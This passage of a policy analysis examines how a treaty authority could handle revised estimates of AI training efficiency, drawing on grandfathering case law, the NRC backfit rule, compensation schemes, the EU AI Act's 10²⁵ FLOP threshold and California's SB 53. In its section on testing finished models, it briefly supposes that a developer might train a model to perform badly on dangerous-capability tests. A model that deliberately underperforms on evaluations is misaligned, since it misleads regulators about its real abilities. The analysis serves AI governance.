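A second appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, then struck down an exemption of the usual kind, the grandfathering provision in new ozone standards (*Murray Energy v. EPA*, 2019). The EPA had put that provision in the final rule itself, according to MJB&A's *D.C. Circuit Issues Decision Regarding Stringency of 2015 Ozone Standard* (2019). *DC Circuit*, a law firm's note by tburggraff (2021), explains that the provision exempted permit applications already in process from the new standard, and suggests that the decision may be the end of grandfathering for these permits.

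Both cases were about applications that were still pending when the standards changed, so they are not precedent for cancelling a valid permit later. The court struck down Avenal's permit because the EPA should never have issued it, not because the standards changed afterwards. The example run is in a better position because it already has approval. A developer still waiting for a decision when A rose to 16 would be in Avenal's position, and should expect the authority to apply the new figure.

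The cases also suggest that a grandfathering clause belongs in both the treaty and the national law that implements it. If either required every run to meet the current cap, an American agency might be unable to protect approved runs by regulation, let alone by a promise to one developer.

### Pausing a run for review

If the run is under way, the authority can pause it while it works out what the revision means for the developer. A short pause does little harm, because the developer can save the partly trained model, leave its chips idle or use them for other work, and later resume training from the same point. The authority also keeps all its options, some of which it would lose if it let the run finish.

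The pause has to come quickly. On 1,000 H100s, the example run would reach the revised cap of 6.25 × 10²³ FLOP in a little over seven days. If the authority published the new figure when the run was halfway through, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, it would have about seven hours to act before the run passed the revised cap.

The main objection is that officials may have nothing new to consider in a review. If they only multiply the run's FLOP by the new A, they will get 1.92 × 10²⁵ again, so a useful review has to look at evidence about the run itself. If A rose because of another laboratory's secret technique, the authority can check the developer's code for that technique. If the code doesn't use it, the old figure may still be right for this run. If A rose because researchers had corrected their records of ordinary training methods, the run is probably about as efficient as the new figure implies, and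 the authority should consider ending it early.

A review also needs a deadline and a cap that stays fixed during the pause. The MIRI draft sets no time limit on its technical body's power to pause a run. If a treaty applied the cap for the month when training resumes, the delay alone could put a run over the cap. With a 6-month doubling time, a three-month pause from month 24 would lower the cap from 6.25 × 10²³ to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the run had already used. The review should therefore apply the revised cap for month 24.

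### The nuclear backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "backfitting" for imposing new requirements on a plant it has already licensed. According to eCFR's *Backfitting*, which gives the rule as it stood in July 2026, the NRC may normally order such a change only if it would substantially increase the protection of the public or of national security, and only if that increase justifies the costs to the plant. The NRC must document its analysis, which considers, among other things, how the change would affect the risk of a radioactive release, what it would cost to shut the plant down for the work, and whether the new requirement is temporary.

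The NRC can skip the cost-benefit test if a plant does not comply with its licence or with existing rules, if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. It must order any change that is necessary for adequate protection, and cost matters only in choosing how to carry it out. In an emergency, it can act first and write its justification afterwards.

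The NRC describes backfitting in its guidelines as an expected part of regulation, and says in further guidance that the formal review makes regulation more predictable. The rule protects a licence holder by setting out what the regulator must prove before changing a plant's requirements, whereas grandfathering would keep those requirements the same.

If a treaty copied the rule, its effect on the example run would depend on what the approval certified. If the approval certified that the run was within the published cap, the run complied with its licence, and the authority would have to show that stopping it was worth the cost. If the approval certified that the run's effective compute was below the ceiling, the authority could treat the run as non-compliant and would not have to show this. Nor would it have to if the treaty defined the ceiling as the minimum level of adequate protection.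 That definition would make little sense if the states had set the ceiling far below the level they thought dangerous, because a run at 1.92 times the ceiling might still be adequately safe.

The rule's timing suits reactors much better than training runs. A reactor operates for decades, so the NRC can spend months on its analysis, and it is not allowed to delay other licensing decisions in the meantime. A training run might end before the analysis had properly begun. A compute authority would have to pause the run first and justify the pause within days, as the NRC may do in an emergency.

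Another part of the rule would transfer more easily. When a plant can reach adequate protection in several ways, its owner can ordinarily choose among them. The developer in the example could similarly choose between stopping at the revised cap and completing the run on condition that it does not release the model. It knows better than the authority which option would cost it less.

A developer that concealed an efficient technique should not benefit from this test. The NRC has a separate rule on revoking or suspending licences "for cause", and a compute treaty could likewise deal with misconduct separately from revised estimates.

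### Cancellation with compensation

The authority can enforce the ceiling by withdrawing its approval, which requires the developer to stop training or delete the model. Because the mistake was the authority's, public money covers some or all of the developer's loss. German offshore wind developers won a similar right to payment for planning work that a new law had made useless.

Compensation for the computing time alone would be fairly cheap. At the H100 price given by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million. If the chips last three years, the two-week example run uses up about $400,000 of that. Electricity, staff and data would add to the total. The developer could claim far more if the treaty also covered lost profits, but nobody knows what an unfinished model would have earned.

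It seems reasonable for the authority to pay costs the developer incurred in reliance on the approval, but not expected profits. If the authority had to cover profits, it would owe the most for the most valuable models, which are probably also the most capable. A developer that hid a technique should get nothing.

The main objection to compensation is that it could discourage the authority from correcting its estimates. A higher A lowers the cap for every developer at once, so one revision could produce many claims. Officials who had to pay them from their own budget might prefer to wait for more data. The treaty could reduce this problem by creating a separate fund for claims, run by people who don't publish A.

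Scher and colleagues discuss compensation only for chips, which they suggest the United States could acquire through its power to take private property for public purposes. Buying back chips is simpler than buying back a model, because inspectors can count chips and take them away. A developer can be paid to delete a finished model but, as Barnett argues, can't prove that no copy survives, so cancelling a run works best before the model exists.

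### Deducting the excess from later runs

The authority could instead let the example run stand and require the developer's later runs to be smaller. The European Union settles revised budget contributions similarly, by adding to or subtracting from later payments. The developer would keep its model and avoid any interruption, but would not gain permanently from an estimate that was too low.

Before deducting anything, the authority would have to convert the excess into effective compute, because a FLOP buys more capability later on. The example run exceeds the revised cap by 5.75 × 10²³ FLOP. In month 36, with a 6-month doubling time, the cap for a whole run is only 1.56 × 10²³, so a direct subtraction would leave less than nothing. In effective compute, the excess is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to 1.44 × 10²³ actual FLOP in month 36:

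```
excess in month 24:    1.2 × 10²⁴ × 16 − 10²⁵  = 9.2 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP
deduction in month 36: 9.2 × 10²⁴ / 64         = 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP
cap that remains:      1.56 × 10²³ − 1.44 × 10²³ = 1.25 × 10²² FLOP
```

The deduction would take up 92 per cent of the developer's next run. The authority could spread it over ten runs, taking about 9 per cent from each, but the developer might close or stop training before the authority had deducted the full amount.

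A bigger problem is that the limits in the treaty proposals apply to each run, not to a developer's total over a period. A total makes sense for budget payments or greenhouse gases, where a smaller amount later can offset a larger one now, but training a weaker model next year does not make this year's model safer. Deductions might still be useful for removing the commercial advantage from an overrun that everyone agreed was harmless, but they do not enforce a ceiling on capability.

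### Limits on further training or release

The remaining option is to leave the completed training alone and restrict what the developer does next. The MIRI draft takes this approach to older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for new runs. People could keep using these models, but the draft classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training" and prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

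Scher and colleagues chose this rule partly because governments can't realistically stop people from using older models, many of which developers have published for download. Governments can stop large modifications, because these take a lot of computing power. At the draft's chip speeds, sixteen H100s would need about ten weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP. It also wasn't obvious to Scher and colleagues that just using the models of August 2025 would bring superintelligence much closer.

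These reasons fit some approved runs better than others. If the developer has published the model from the example run, the authority is in much the same position as governments with the older models. If the developer has not released it, the authority can still keep it off the internet, and the argument from practicality fails. Because the authority gave the developer permission, it also has a duty to that developer that it does not have to someone who trained a model before there were any rules.

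The MIRI limit would allow the developer to add about 8 per cent to the example run's compute. But the limit applies to each post-training run, and the draft does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would add three-quarters of the original compute. Inspectors could refuse to approve them, since each is above 10²² FLOP, but limiting the total would be safer. Like the cap on new runs, the limit would also have to fall as methods improved.

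Existing models can become more capable even under a strict limit on training. Scher and colleagues point out that someone could discover a prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. They argue that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more invasive measures.

Restricting release has a similar weakness, because it reduces the number of people who can misuse the model without making the model less capable. The authority could let the developer offer the model only through the developer's own servers, or use it only internally. Both arrangements are easier to reverse than publishing the model, but a thief could still copy it, and the developer could still use it privately to speed up its own AI research.

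### Testing the finished model

Once a run is finished, the authority could test the model instead of arguing about A. Scher and colleagues settled for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, but that reason no longer applies once the model exists. They don't draw this conclusion, but their draft gives the technical body the power to test finished models.

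A test has an advantage over a revised estimate because it provides evidence about the specific model rather than about training methods in general. It could clear a developer that never had the secret technique behind the revision, and it could also reveal that a model trained well within the cap is dangerous.

A broad test of general ability would help show whether the run had exceeded the ceiling. The authority would compare the new model with one trained at about 10²⁵ FLOP using the methods of the base date. If the new model did no better, its effective compute was probably within the ceiling, whatever the published A. A separate test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would show whether the model was safe enough to release, since a model could pass either test and fail the other.

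Tests of danger are the less reliable of the two. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can estimate risks from historical data and known kinds of failure. Advanced AI systems are new and change quickly, so they may pose dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A better prompt could also bring out an ability that testers missed. A developer with a lot of money at stake might also train its model to do badly on the tests.

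How much a good result should reassure the authority depends on how often the tests catch a dangerous model. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous before testing, and d the share of dangerous models that the tests catch. If harmless models always pass, then:

```
chance of danger after a pass = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)
```

To take invented numbers, suppose the authority thought there was a 2 per cent chance of danger when it approved the example run, and the revision raises this to 6 per cent. If the tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to 1.3 per cent, which is below the original estimate. If they catch half, a pass lowers it only to 3.1 per cent. The tests have to catch about 68 per cent for a pass to bring the chance back to 2 per cent. People who would rely on tests must believe that the detection rate is high, while their critics reply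 that nobody can measure it for dangers that nobody has imagined.

Good results are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones. A test that finds a dangerous ability is enough to block release, even if the run was below every published cap. A clean result might justify releasing a model that is 1.92 times over the revised cap, particularly if the states had set a cautious ceiling, but it would be a poor reason to release one that is 48 times over. The authority should keep the right to retest the model, because methods of bringing out its abilities will improve.

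Tests can't replace the estimate for an unfinished run. The authority can test partly trained copies during a pause, but passing a test halfway through training does not mean the completed model would pass.

### Choosing by stage

The best choice depends mostly on what the authority can still prevent. The table assumes an honest developer and a revision about as large as the one from 8 to 6 months.

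| Stage when the authority revises A | Most suitable option | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Approved but not begun | Cancellation, or approval of a smaller run | Payment for wasted preparation |
| Under way | Pause and fresh review | Decision within days, on the revised cap for month 24 |
| Finished but not released | Limit on release while the authority tests the model | Deadline for the tests |
| Released | Grandfathering for existing use | New tests for models on the developer's servers |
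| Due for further training | Limit on the total added compute | Several small runs count together |

The case for enforcing the revised cap is strongest before training begins, because no model exists yet and the developer has spent relatively little. If the developer wants to go ahead, the authority can offer it a run of up to 6.25 × 10²³ FLOP. If a run of that size is of no use, the developer should be able to hand back the approval and claim its costs.

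The right response to a run under way depends largely on how far it has got. If the run is at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the developer can still finish a smaller model within the revised cap. If it is at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stopping it would prevent only the last 8 per cent of the training. The authority might then do better to let the run finish and concentrate on testing the model.

An unreleased model is the hardest case, as it was for the law on retroactivity. The developer has paid for all the training and earned nothing from it, while the authority has its last good chance to keep the model from spreading. Testing is worth the delay, but it needs a deadline. If the authority still has no evidence of danger after, say, 60 days, it should have to allow release, pay for a further delay, or justify a permanent ban under a test like the NRC's.

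Once a model's weights are public, full grandfathering may only acknowledge that the authority can no longer withdraw it. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the authority can still withdraw it if a later test goes badly. In both cases, inspectors can use the revised figure to decide which models to examine first.

### Applicants refused under the old figure

When a revision lowers A, approved runs stay below the ceiling, but some developers will have been refused runs that they could have done safely. Suppose that in month 24 a developer asked to train with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At A = 8, the run's effective compute was 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the authority refused. In month 30 the authority revises the doubling time to 12 months. This lowers A for month 24 to 4, so the run's effective compute would have been 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the ceiling.

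The developer can apply again, but six months have passed. Even with a 12-month doubling time, the cap for month 30 is 1.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the authority would have to refuse the same run again. However, the developer could use the methods of month 30 to match the original model with about 1.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the cap. Its real loss is the six months and any customers who went to a rival in that time.

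The authority could also approve the original run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, provided the developer used only the methods it declared in month 24. With the methods of month 30, the same run would have an effective compute of 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13 per cent above the ceiling. If the first application included the month-24 code, inspectors could use it to check that the developer complied.

Whether the authority owes anything more depends on whether the refusal was wrong. If the treaty defines the cap by the published figure, the authority applied the law correctly in month 24. It should then notify refused applicants of the revision, decide quickly on any new application and charge no second fee. Avenal's case supports a limited remedy of this kind. The Ninth Circuit agreed that fairness favoured the company, but held that the remedy for the EPA's delay was a court order to make a decision, not a permit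 under the old standards. The same principle would help a refused developer, because a new decision would use the lower A.

The case for compensating a developer whose approved run is cancelled does not extend to one whose application is refused. The first has spent money because the authority approved its run, while the second has mainly lost the cost of applying and an opportunity whose value nobody can prove. Also, an authority that sets a low cap out of caution expects to refuse some runs that are below the ceiling. If it had to pay compensation for each of them, it would soon have to abandon its safety margin.

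Compensation would miss many of the people affected anyway. Some developers would have trained larger models under a higher cap, but they never applied to do so. The developer in the example presumably chose 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the cap was 1.25 × 10²⁴. Nobody could reliably identify these developers or work out what they had lost.

The authority should pay if it was at fault, for instance if it had data showing slower progress and failed to publish them, or missed a legal deadline for its decision. To make such a claim, the developer would need to know why the authority refused. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let American or Chinese inspectors withhold approval without having to give reasons, and the developer could not appeal directly. Its government could raise a concern with the other state, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond within five days. If that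 failed, the government could turn to the Executive Council. But the Council acts by consensus, so the country whose inspector refused the run could also block the remedy.

Under the draft, the technical body may also allow exceptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, and these can go above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. A developer who was refused and has a narrow use in mind could ask for such an exception without waiting for a new estimate of A.

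It may be reasonable to demand more evidence for raising the cap than for lowering it, because a refusal is easier to correct than an approval. If the authority accepts the 12-month figure and approves the run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with month-24 methods, and later research restores the 8-month figure, the finished model is 60 per cent above the ceiling. If the authority waits three more months for better data and the 12-month figure holds, the developer loses those months.

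## What a published revision policy does to legal certainty

Developers would find any of these options easier to accept if they knew beforehand which one the authority would choose. The authority can tell them by publishing a revision policy, a set of rules on when it revises its figures, who makes the revisions and what legal effect they have. Opponents of revisable caps can object that no policy will help, because the revisions themselves destroy legal certainty.

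### The argument against revisable caps

Hardly anyone has made this argument about training compute, but it is easy to reconstruct from what legal certainty requires:

1. To plan a training run, a developer must know the limit that will apply to it.
2. A revision changes that limit.
3. Developers can't foresee revisions.

If all three premises are true, developers can't plan their runs, and a revisable cap is incompatible with legal certainty.

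The first premise is right about single runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests that developers typically settle a run's compute three to four weeks before training starts. A developer with 1,000 H100s would therefore need the limit to hold for about six weeks, from that decision to the end of the example run, and one with 100 H100s would need about 24 weeks. The premise is weaker for longer plans. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and its owner already has to guess at demand, chip prices and the cost of electricity over that time. A treaty could guarantee the owner a cap for each of those years only if it fixed the whole schedule at the start and ignored later research.

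Whether the second premise is true depends on the treaty. If the cap for month 24 is fixed once published, or if approved runs keep the old figure, a revision changes the limit only for people who have not yet applied. The cap they face would have been lower anyway, because it falls every month even without a revision.

The third premise is stronger than it looks. If revisions are news in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense, nobody can predict their direction, so a better first estimate leaves developers with less information for predicting revisions. If revisions are noise, developers might predict some of them, but a competent authority would already have corrected its first estimate for the predictable part.

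Developers can still foresee the likely range of revisions. The corrected doubling time from Ho and colleagues, for example, was inside the interval in their preprint. But planning for that range means giving up a lot of compute. A developer who had planned for the fast end of the interval would have used less than a fifth of the compute that the central figure allowed.

### Whether a known procedure is enough

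Defenders of a revisable cap can reply that people often plan around a procedure instead of a number. A borrower with a variable-rate mortgage doesn't know next year's interest rate, but knows who will set it and roughly when, and can work out what any new rate would cost. Similarly, the IMF and Eurostat advise statistics offices to announce their revision schedule in advance and to explain any change they make outside it.

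The reply works only if revisions are fairly small. Suppose a developer knows that A for month 24 may change, so it cautiously plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 80 per cent of the published cap. The following table assumes that the treaty applies the revised cap to approved runs.

| Revision of A for month 24 | Revised cap (FLOP) | Position of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 1.11 × 10²⁴ | Within the cap |
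| 8 to 10 | 10²⁴ | Exactly at the cap |
| 8 to 16 | 6.25 × 10²³ | 1.6 times the cap |
| 8 to 400 | 2.5 × 10²² | 40 times the cap |

In the first two rows, the developer is in much the same position as the borrower. In the last two, knowing the date of the announcement hardly helps, as with a borrower whose payments might rise fiftyfold. To remain compliant after a revision as large as the one from 8.4 months to 6.1, a developer would have to use less than half of the published cap. To remain compliant after a switch to Scher's forecast of 20-fold yearly progress, shown in the last row, it could use only 2 per cent.

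A policy could limit the size of each revision. If no revision could more than halve the cap, the move from 8 to 400 would take six revisions. Developers could adjust to each one, but with two revisions a year, the authority would spend about two and a half years enforcing a cap it knew was too high.

The better response to large revisions is to protect approved runs, at least from penalties and from cancellation without compensation. Developers who have not yet applied would still face the uncertainty, but they have less to lose. A procedure can therefore only partly replace a fixed number, and a policy that sets dates without specifying how a revision affects approved runs would omit the information developers need most.

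### A calendar and a period of notice

A fixed calendar protects developers from surprise. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's compute threshold twice a year. In the example run, a developer with 100 H100s needs the limit to hold for 24 weeks. If a treaty authority published revisions every 26 weeks, the run would fit between two of them, provided the developer settled its plans within two weeks of the first. It would not fit between quarterly revisions.

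European lawmakers recently had to decide whether rules in a different part of their AI law should start on fixed dates or only once a condition was met. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment. The rules would have started to apply once the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Companies can plan around those dates, but they may have to comply before the standards are ready.

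Fixed dates also burden officials. The same amendments gave the Commission deadlines for other follow-up work, and the Commission stated in the minutes of the Council of the EU that it was "deeply concerned" about those deadlines. An authority that had to publish a new A on a set day might have to choose between a poor estimate and a late one. The policy could help by letting the authority announce on that day that the evidence did not justify a change.

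A calendar also delays urgent corrections. If inspectors found a secret technique a week after a revision date, the authority would have to spend almost six months approving runs under a figure it knew to be wrong. The calendar therefore needs an emergency exception, like the thirty-day changes in the MIRI draft. But it would provide little certainty if officials could use the exception whenever they liked, so the authority should have to publish its reason, and the emergency figure should lapse unless another body confirms it.

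Notice is the time between announcing a revision and giving it legal effect. It lets developers finish or redesign a run before the cap changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics in effect gives notice of its payroll revisions by publishing a preliminary benchmark months before the final one. For a compute cap, longer notice also gives developers more time to lawfully start runs that the authority now believes exceed the cap.

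### A minimum size and a rule for plain errors

A policy can state that a revision has legal effect only if it exceeds a certain size. The authority would still publish every change, but a minor one would not put anyone's run over the cap. With a minimum of 25 per cent, raising A from 8 to 9 would not change the legal cap, but raising it from 8 to 16 would.

The EU's practice suggests that such a minimum need not be tiny. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a company to estimate its training compute by any method, provided that it documents its assumptions and the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures may be hard to obtain, particularly before training is complete. If a treaty authority accepted the same margin, a developer that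 declared 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the example run might use as much as 1.56 × 10²⁴, which is 25 per cent over the cap. It would make little sense to tolerate that error and then reopen approvals because A had risen by 12.5 per cent.

Small revisions can add up, though. If A rises from 8 to 9.6 and then to 11.5, each step is only 20 per cent, but the total increase is 44 per cent. The authority should therefore compare each new figure with the last one that had legal effect, not the last one it published. A minimum size also gives developers and governments a reason to dispute whether a revision is 24 per cent or 26.

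Plain errors need their own rule, as a calculation mistake in the American consumer price index shows. In September 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced the mistake and published corrected figures for January to August of that year. Social Security pensions rise with this index, and the mistake had also made the increase for December 1999 too small, at 2.4 per cent instead of 2.5. The Bureau corrected the data, but Congress decided what the government owed to people who had already received the wrong payment, and it passed a law to make up the difference.

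A compute authority could divide the work in the same way. If an official had set the cap from the mislabelled chart in the paper by Ho and colleagues, the estimators should correct it as soon as they notice, without waiting for the next scheduled date or checking whether the correction meets the minimum size, because nobody benefits from approving more runs under a misprint. The authority should decide separately what happens to a run it has already approved, giving the developer's reliance as much weight as it would after any other revision. The American correction was easy to accept because it gave pensioners more money. A correction that lowers a cap is more like taking back an overpayment, which would have been much harder.

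The rule would need to define plain errors narrowly, because officials in a hurry would be tempted to label other changes as corrections to avoid waiting for the next scheduled revision. One workable test is whether the estimators departed from their published method. Copying the wrong number from a chart would count as a plain error, but switching from Ho's estimates to Scher's would not.

### The estimator, the archive and appeals

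An authority that both estimates A and approves runs could use one task to influence the other. It might raise A just before deciding on an application it disliked, or delay a revision that would embarrass it. Even if it did neither, a developer whose application it refused would suspect it of manipulating the estimate. Having a separate body estimate A protects applicants from such manipulation and the authority from being accused of it.

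ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and advise on matters including how to classify models. The Commission itself keeps the powers to change the compute threshold, enforce the rules for models above it and fine companies that break them.

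Separating the estimator from the licensing body also has drawbacks. The best evidence on training efficiency would come from the code and compute records that developers submit with their applications, so the estimator would need access to the licensing body's most sensitive files. People who understand those files have often worked for the developers or may hope to. An estimator with no responsibility for approvals might also adopt an elegant new method without considering how many runs it would put over the cap.

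A less expensive option is for the authority to archive every set of figures it publishes, known as a vintage, with the date, data and method. A developer could then prove which cap was in force when it applied. After some years, once there were enough vintages to compare, the archive would also show how large revisions usually are. That would help developers decide how much of the cap to leave unused and lenders decide what to charge for the risk. Some of the underlying data might have to stay secret for a while to keep efficient methods from spreading.

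Appeals protect developers whose own run does not fit the general estimate. The European Commission's guidelines allow a company that notifies the Commission of a model above the EU threshold to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, forecasts and details of the training. The company must supply the evidence. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file, and the final decision must include reasons. The company's duties continue in the meantime.

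A compute treaty could borrow most of this. A developer that showed it lacked the secret technique behind a higher A could keep its approval. Letting every developer contest A itself would be riskier, since all of them would want it lower and the authority could spend all year arguing about it. A single period for objections before each revision takes effect would probably be enough.

In the EU, a developer's duties continue during an appeal. That rule would be harsher under a cap, because the developer's run would stay paused. The authority would have to decide the appeal using the cap that applied when the appeal began, as with a pause for review.

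### The rush for approvals before a tightening

If developers expect the cap to fall, they have good reason to apply before it does. Suppose the authority announces that A for month 24 has risen from 8 to 16 and that the new figure will take effect in 60 days. A developer with 1,000 H100s could complete four runs the size of the example run in that time, each at 1.92 times the revised cap. The notice period would protect developers' plans, but it would also lead them to carry out some runs sooner than they otherwise would.

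Developers may also rush to get approval for runs they don't firmly intend to carry out. An approval is easy to get now and might become impossible to get later, so a developer might apply for several and then decide which to use. Requiring a full application for each run and letting unused approvals expire would discourage this.

EU law also gives companies an incentive to release high-risk systems early. According to Legal 500, a system that goes on the market before the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that releases its system on 1 December 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a competitor releasing a day later would face. Companies have had plenty of notice, but it is hard to say how many will hurry because of this.

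Part of the rush is avoidable because part of the fall in the cap is predictable. With an 8-month doubling time, a cap that changed once a year would drop by 65 per cent at once, which creates a strong reason to hurry. If it changed every month, each drop would be about 8 per cent. The authority could therefore publish the predictable decline in monthly steps and reserve the less frequent dates for revisions.

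A cut-off date can limit the remaining rush to file under the old figure, because only applications complete by that date keep it. The US Environmental Protection Agency used such a date in its 2013 rule on fine particles. If the cut-off is the moment of the announcement, nobody can file in response, but developers who had spent months preparing and were a day from filing lose the old figure. A cut-off also moves some of the rush earlier. If revisions follow a fixed calendar, cautious developers would file just before each one in case it went against them.

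In a standstill, the authority stops granting approvals between the announcement and the day the new figure takes effect. This prevents the rush completely, but it also delays harmless runs. Two 60-day standstills a year would close the approval system for a third of the time. The authority could limit the standstill to runs under the old cap and over the new one, here between 6.25 × 10²³ and 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But this would have the same effect on new applicants as applying the new cap immediately, so they would get no notice.

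It is probably best to accept that result openly and give a notice period to developers with approved runs but not to new applicants, because a developer in the middle of a run could lose training it has paid for, while a new applicant loses only its preparations. The figures would also have to stay secret until publication, as market-moving statistics do, because anyone who heard a leak could start the rush early.

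### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act contains a compute threshold that officials may revise, so it can serve as a test of the argument, since no treaty cap exists. The Act classifies a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

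The presumption triggers duties rather than a ban. The company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a model's recall from the market, but not merely because the model crossed the threshold. A wrong threshold therefore harms companies much less than a wrong cap would.

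Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, "when necessary" for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change, but sets no schedule, notice period or minimum size for one. The European Commission (2025) notes that it must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, but mentions no such duty for the compute threshold.

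Article 51(3) does not specify whether the threshold, which dates from 2023, should rise or fall. If the aim is to keep covering models of the same capability, and efficiency triples each year, the threshold should fall almost 16-fold in two and a half years, to 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the aim is to keep covering the largest models of the day, it should rise with them. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the threshold would rise to between 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same two and a half years, at least about 500 times the threshold under the first aim. If a revision policy gave dates and procedures but no aim, developers would still have to guess both the direction and the size of any change.

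The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", either by changing the number or by adding further thresholds. It adds in its guidelines that the level of capability that counts as most advanced will change over time. The ceiling in a compute treaty would instead keep the permitted capability fixed.

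Critics want the threshold raised. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators can examine only a limited number. They accept that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but weigh this against that limit and the chance that society will learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. They admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

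One suggestion is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size, so that the Commission would not have to estimate efficiency at all. But a company's duties would then depend on what a rival had trained, which the company might not know when it planned its own run. This uncertainty would do limited harm, because the threshold could only rise, and a company that planned around the old figure would at worst have prepared for duties it no longer had.

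The question became more pressing in 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that reviewing the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The July amendments to the Act left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. No delegated act changing the threshold appears to have followed, so the Commission seems to have begun enforcement in August with the original threshold.

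This history is a problem for the argument against revisable rules. The number has not changed, so the second premise has not yet come true, and companies still don't know how long 10²⁵ will last. They are uncertain because the power to revise has no set schedule, and publishing one would remove much of that uncertainty. Supporters of the argument can fairly answer that the EU case is an easy one, because raising the threshold would free companies from duties and few would complain of broken expectations. Under a treaty, the revisions that mattered would be those that lower the cap, and developers would object to them far more strongly.

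Companies that released a general-purpose model before 2 August 2025, when the Act's duties began, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, they need not retrain a model, or remove what it learned from particular data, if this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Companies that were still training a model on the starting date got no such extension. The Commission invited those that expected difficulties to contact it early, and promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first model in the systemic-risk class. These transitional rules do not cover a later change of threshold.

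Article 51 has no rule for models classified under an old threshold either. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption would probably no longer apply to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. The Act would still let the Commission designate that model as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. If the Commission lowered the figure to 5 × 10²⁴, a model already on sale and trained with 8 × 10²⁴ would newly meet the test, and the company would apparently have two weeks to notify the Commission. A delegated act could include transitional rules for such cases.

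It is also unclear how a company can get an ageing model removed from the class. If the Commission designated the model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. A company whose model was classified because of its compute can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the guidelines describe no later opportunity to do so, even though newer models may overtake the old one within a year.

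The Commission can also change what counts toward the threshold without changing the number. Its guidelines list several kinds of computation that companies need not count, including the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. The Commission notes that the list may change as technology evolves, and it can amend or withdraw the guidelines. If it began to count the larger model's training, as Aguirre proposes, some small models could immediately cross 10²⁵ FLOP. A revision policy for a compute cap would therefore have to cover the counting rules as well as A.

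### California's annual review

Unlike the EU, California has a fixed schedule for reviewing its compute threshold. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Like the EU rules, it imposes duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but does not forbid training above the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, including the one that contains the threshold.

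The department must consider how long before training a developer could tell whether the law would cover its model. Officials must therefore weigh the argument's first premise, that planning needs a known limit, each time they consider a change.

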